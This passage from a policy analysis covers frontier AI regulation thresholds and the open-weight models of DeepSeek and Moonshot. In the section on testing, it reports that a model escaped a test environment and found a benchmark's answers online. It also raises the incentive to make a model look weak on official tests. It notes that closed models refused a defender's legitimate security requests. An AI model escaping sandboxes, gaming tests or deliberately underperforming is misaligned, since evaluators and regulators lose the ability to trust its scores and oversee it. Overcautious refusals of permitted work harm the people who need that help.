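The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. The June draft would have required licensed auditors to review every large developer twice a year. The July bill requires licensed verifiers only for developers in the very large tier. Verifiers would judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, while the ordinary yearly audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. Developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. The Government Accountability Office would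 report every year on how many verifiers exist and what keeps others out of the market.

The ordinary audit has no such provision and would be due a year after the bill became law, whether or not enough auditors existed. A laboratory with $80 million in revenue and just over $1 billion in spending would also need one, so it would compete with much larger developers for the same few auditors.

### After the November 2026 elections

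The FRONTIER Act had not become law when voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

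On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal one does. Under it, California could still write rules for small companies with dangerous models, if courts accepted that these were more protective. She has not released the full text.

A federal floor would do less for companies that want one set of rules. Illinois could keep its audits and New York its fees, and someone would have to decide whether the federal or state law protects people more. The FRONTIER Act would require audits of some companies with far less than $500 million in revenue, while Illinois's audits cover compliance with its own section on frameworks and transparency, so either law could be considered stronger.

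Democrats are also four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill. Any federal law in the next two years will therefore probably need Republican support, which gives supporters of stronger preemption some leverage. States may act before Congress does. Fiefia withdrew a Utah bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier this year, but he plans to reintroduce it.

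## DeepSeek and Moonshot: small companies with powerful models

Exempting small firms from frontier safety rules is safe only if small firms don't build dangerous models. Two Chinese companies, both with tiny staffs compared with Google's, test that assumption. DeepSeek in January 2025 and Moonshot AI in October 2026 each released a model close to the best in the world and let anyone download the weights.

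### DeepSeek's R1 and the $6 million figure

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, and Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20% a few days later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the first publicly available closed model with the same benchmark score. Press reports at the time put DeepSeek's staff at fewer than 200, below the EU's headcount limit for a small or medium-sized firm.

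Many reports said R1 cost about $6 million. t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking* cites DeepSeek's own figure of roughly $5.6 million for V3, the general model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1. That figure covers only the chip time for V3's final training run. DeepSeek also paid for staff, data, earlier experiments and the extra training that produced R1.

DeepSeek's full spending is not public. If the $5.6 million run made up the same share of its research computing as Epoch AI estimates final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, that computing would have cost $25 million to $46 million in total, before salaries. Even the higher figure is well below the $100 million training cost at which SB 1047 would have covered a single model.

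Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek was close to raising about $12 billion, with Tencent among the main backers.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek released R1. According to Maldonado, the original text also covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that clause. The timing suggests that legislators had DeepSeek in mind, though Maldonado does not make that connection.

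The clause would have been hard to apply to DeepSeek. If the stronger model also had to be above 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's list in May 2026 had only three candidates, and o1 was not one of them. A regulator would also have needed proof of whose outputs DeepSeek had used. OpenAI, Anthropic and American officials have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on American models' outputs. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that several leading Chinese laboratories reject such claims.

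### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, founded in Beijing in early 2023, had roughly 300 employees when it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. But it is large by valuation, at about $50 billion according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

Moonshot then trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October and released as open weights on 4 November. Raschka calculated that on that day the model matched a closed model Anthropic had released 64 days earlier, a lag about half as long as R1's. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

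Other measures show a larger gap. Tom's Hardware reports that K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The three-month estimate is therefore near the low end.

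Moonshot also tried to limit what criminals could do with the model. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed cyberattack material from the training text and from the exercises for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but kept general programming material. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

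Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. General programming skill evidently carries over to hacking, which limits the effect of removing the obvious material. Someone could also train the missing skills back in, though a model with nearly three trillion parameters is expensive to modify.

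The restraint was still useful because the released model scored below DeepSeek's, so it did not become the most capable open hacking tool on this test. No law required the restraint, and Moonshot alone decided that 81% was low enough.

### Would a 10^26 or $500 million test cover them?

DeepSeek's R1 is clearly below the American compute threshold. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, $5.6 million buys about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real number was probably lower. Because R1 is below the threshold, DeepSeek's revenue doesn't matter under the state laws.

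Moonshot's case is less certain because the company has not disclosed K3's chip hours or the amount of text used to train it, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. It trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Training K3 on the same amount would have taken about 10^25 operations.

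Moonshot's chip supply also suggests that K3.1 Pro is probably below 10^26 operations, though outsiders can't confirm it. Wallstreetcn assumes that Moonshot has thousands of chips of Nvidia's older Hopper generation. If it had 4,000, each running at 10^15 operations a second, they would take more than nine months to reach 10^26, even if they did nothing else. K3.1 Pro also needed what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls "substantially larger post-training compute", which counts toward the total.

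Moonshot will probably pass the revenue test soon. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026) reports that Moonshot's annualised revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by 12, was $300 million in June and more than $1 billion in August. The company expected it to reach $2 billion by the end of the year. If sales grew steadily towards that forecast, Moonshot would bring in about $625 million from August to December alone.

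| Test | DeepSeek's R1 | Moonshot's K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 FLOP (American state laws) | No | Probably not |
| More than $500 million in the previous year | Not public | No for 2025, probably yes for 2026 |
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Probably not | Probably yes |

Lowering the revenue threshold would therefore not end either company's exemption. From January 2027, Moonshot could count as large by revenue and still have no obligations under California's law, not even a transparency report, if K3.1 Pro was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Both companies are also Chinese, so a state attorney general might struggle to collect a fine even if the law did cover them.

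### Why training compute says less about ability

*Distillation* lets a developer benefit from training that somebody else paid for, and that training doesn't count towards the new model's total. Maldonado also points to shortcuts such as pruning (removing less useful parameters) and quantization (storing parameters less precisely), which produce a smaller model with much of the original's ability.

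Observers disagree about how much distillation explains the models' performance. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has accused Moonshot of secretly passing users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, and believes Moonshot then trained on them. But Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", The Decoder reports. Distillation may become harder, because Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and American companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that such measures could widen the Chinese laboratories' lag to as much as nine months.

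Training is becoming more efficient, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that changes to the model's design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. With that gain, 4 × 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 10^26 with the older methods, and the developer would fall below the American threshold.

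*More computation at the time of use* does not increase the training total. Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model, could make 200 to 300 consecutive calls to search engines, programming tools and the like while working on one problem, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. Each call takes computing power, but this happens after training, so it does not count toward any threshold.

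OpenAI's own measurements show how much models can improve without better initial training. In late 2026 the company published its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later training and from reasoning.

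Compute is still a useful measure. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* that when two models use the same amount of compute at the time of use, the one with more training compute tends to do better. K3 is some evidence for this, since it has nearly three times as many parameters as K2, and Mowshowitz attributes many of its gains to its size in *On Kimi K3*, a post on the blog thezvi. Compute still separates the ten-person hiring firm from OpenAI very well, but it separates Moonshot from OpenAI much less well.

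### Testing what the model can do

Weil and colleagues want to filter models first by compute and then by tests of dangerous abilities. Maldonado wants Congress to ask CAISI to define frontier models by their abilities and update the definition regularly. Either approach could cover a model like K3.1 Pro and exempt a large but harmless one.

Government testing of Kimi K3 partly answers the usual objection that a small firm has to pay for tests before it knows whether the law covers it. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the model's hacking ability themselves. Their notice, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the launch date as 16 July and describes the weights as still due by 27 July, so the institutes had results within 11 days. They measured how far the model got towards exploiting each of 41 flaws found in the Chrome browser's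 software since 2023, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 was far behind them but ahead of every other open-weight model, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Governments could test every model near the frontier this way at no cost to the developer. But they would need access before the weights are released, and a developer that publishes its weights on launch day leaves no time for testing. The K3 test also covered only hacking. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would need different specialists and probably more time.

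Benchmark scores can also mislead. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. Cheating like this can inflate a model's score, but a developer that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to make its model look weak on the official test.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Measuring it would take little extra work, because developers already track something like it during training. But it doesn't capture gains from later training and reasoning, which gave R1 much of its ability, and scores from different model families are hard to compare. A law based on perplexity might therefore also fail to cover a future model like R1.

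### Letting a regulator designate a small developer

The EU has the power to designate smaller models, which would let a regulator respond to a company like DeepSeek without changing the rules for thousands of others. CSIS contrasts this power with the size thresholds in American bills.

Companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the law covers them. Weil and colleagues also list concerns that an agency might use its powers more broadly than legislators intended, or lack the expertise to use them well. They suggest writing the purpose into the law, for example by limiting extensions to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that materially increase a particular risk. They also recommend fixed review dates and public consultation. With such limits, the startup that fine-tunes a model on legal contracts would be unlikely to be covered.

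Timing is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. If the EU had designated R1 a month after its release, DeepSeek would have had new duties, but copies of the model would have stayed on thousands of computers. Designation would be more useful for a developer's next model. K3 came out three months before K3.1 Pro, which left enough time to require a safety framework before the second release.

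### Light duties for every developer near the frontier

Weil and colleagues also suggest tiered rules, under which smaller developers would report some information but not run the same evaluations as large ones. California's law already does this for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Extending it to companies like Moonshot would require a lower compute threshold or one based on capabilities.

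The cost would be small for a company of this kind. Even meeting all of California's duties, assumed earlier to require five staff and $1.5 million a year, would cost 0.15% of $1 billion in revenue. A transparency report would cost far less, and Moonshot already publishes much of what one contains.

Critics can fairly object that a report does not make a model safer. Moonshot disclosed its hacking scores voluntarily and then released the weights, and a duty to disclose would have changed neither decision. But such a duty would have given regulators the same information about less open companies, and an incident report on K3's escape in August would have been useful to other developers. Maldonado objects that a threshold set too low becomes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have this effect in time, as the EU safety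 chapter's drafters warned.

### Exempting firms because they trail tested models

Some developers could argue that a model three months behind the leaders adds little danger because larger companies have already tested stronger ones. The EU's code reflects a narrow version of this argument, since it exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one can already be downloaded.

The argument works for that comparison but fails when the stronger model is closed, because its developer can still turn dangerous customers away. The first open-weight model at a given level may be the first that criminals can use freely, even if it is well behind the frontier. A company's rank is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. K3 solved 33.3% of Moonshot's hacking tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81% three months later, but Moonshot was behind the leaders both times.

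Open models also help defenders. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used Zhipu's GLM instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). This is a good reason not to ban open models, but it doesn't show that their developers should skip testing.

The exemption makes the most sense for a developer whose model is less capable than an open-weight model that someone has already tested. Limited this way, it would cover nearly all small-model developers, but it would not have covered Moonshot in July, because its K3 model was then the strongest open-weight model on the institutes' hacking tests.

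### Startups that depend on cheap open models

Many startups have more at stake in the rules for Moonshot than in any rule aimed at startups. Chinese models' share of business use on the model marketplace OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures that @IT cites. Price is the main reason. Moonshot's K3 costs about $0.94 per task, against $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, The Decoder reports. The large crypto exchange Coinbase has nearly halved its AI spending by moving staff to cheaper models, including Kimi, according to Asianet Newsable. A ten-person company that made the same switch might use the savings to hire someone.

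Although K3 is an open-weight model, most small firms will rent it from a hosting company because it is too large for them to run themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup needs 64 or more specialised chips. Under K3's licence, a host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months, and Moonshot has been seeking a 30% share of revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Hosts may pass some of that cost on to customers.

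Measures against the models themselves are a greater threat to these startups. Less than a week after K3's launch, the White House suggested it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, @IT reports, and a trade group for small startups opposed the idea. Some officials have also pushed to put the Chinese developers on trade blacklists, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. A ban would force thousands of firms to change supplier, while requiring Moonshot to test its models would cost those firms almost nothing.

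Startups have an interest in distillation too. Y Combinator, as Willison notes, signed the July open letter in defence of open-weight models. The letter called distillation a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. In its reply, Anthropic asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The hiring firm might distil a large model into a small one that only sorts applications, so any new clause like New York's would need a minimum size to exempt that firm.

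Moonshot's cuts suggest that some precautions have little effect on ordinary customers. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The hiring firm would probably never notice the missing material. A startup that tests its clients' networks would notice, as it did with Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5, but this time the startup, or a criminal group, could download the weights and retrain the model if it had enough money.
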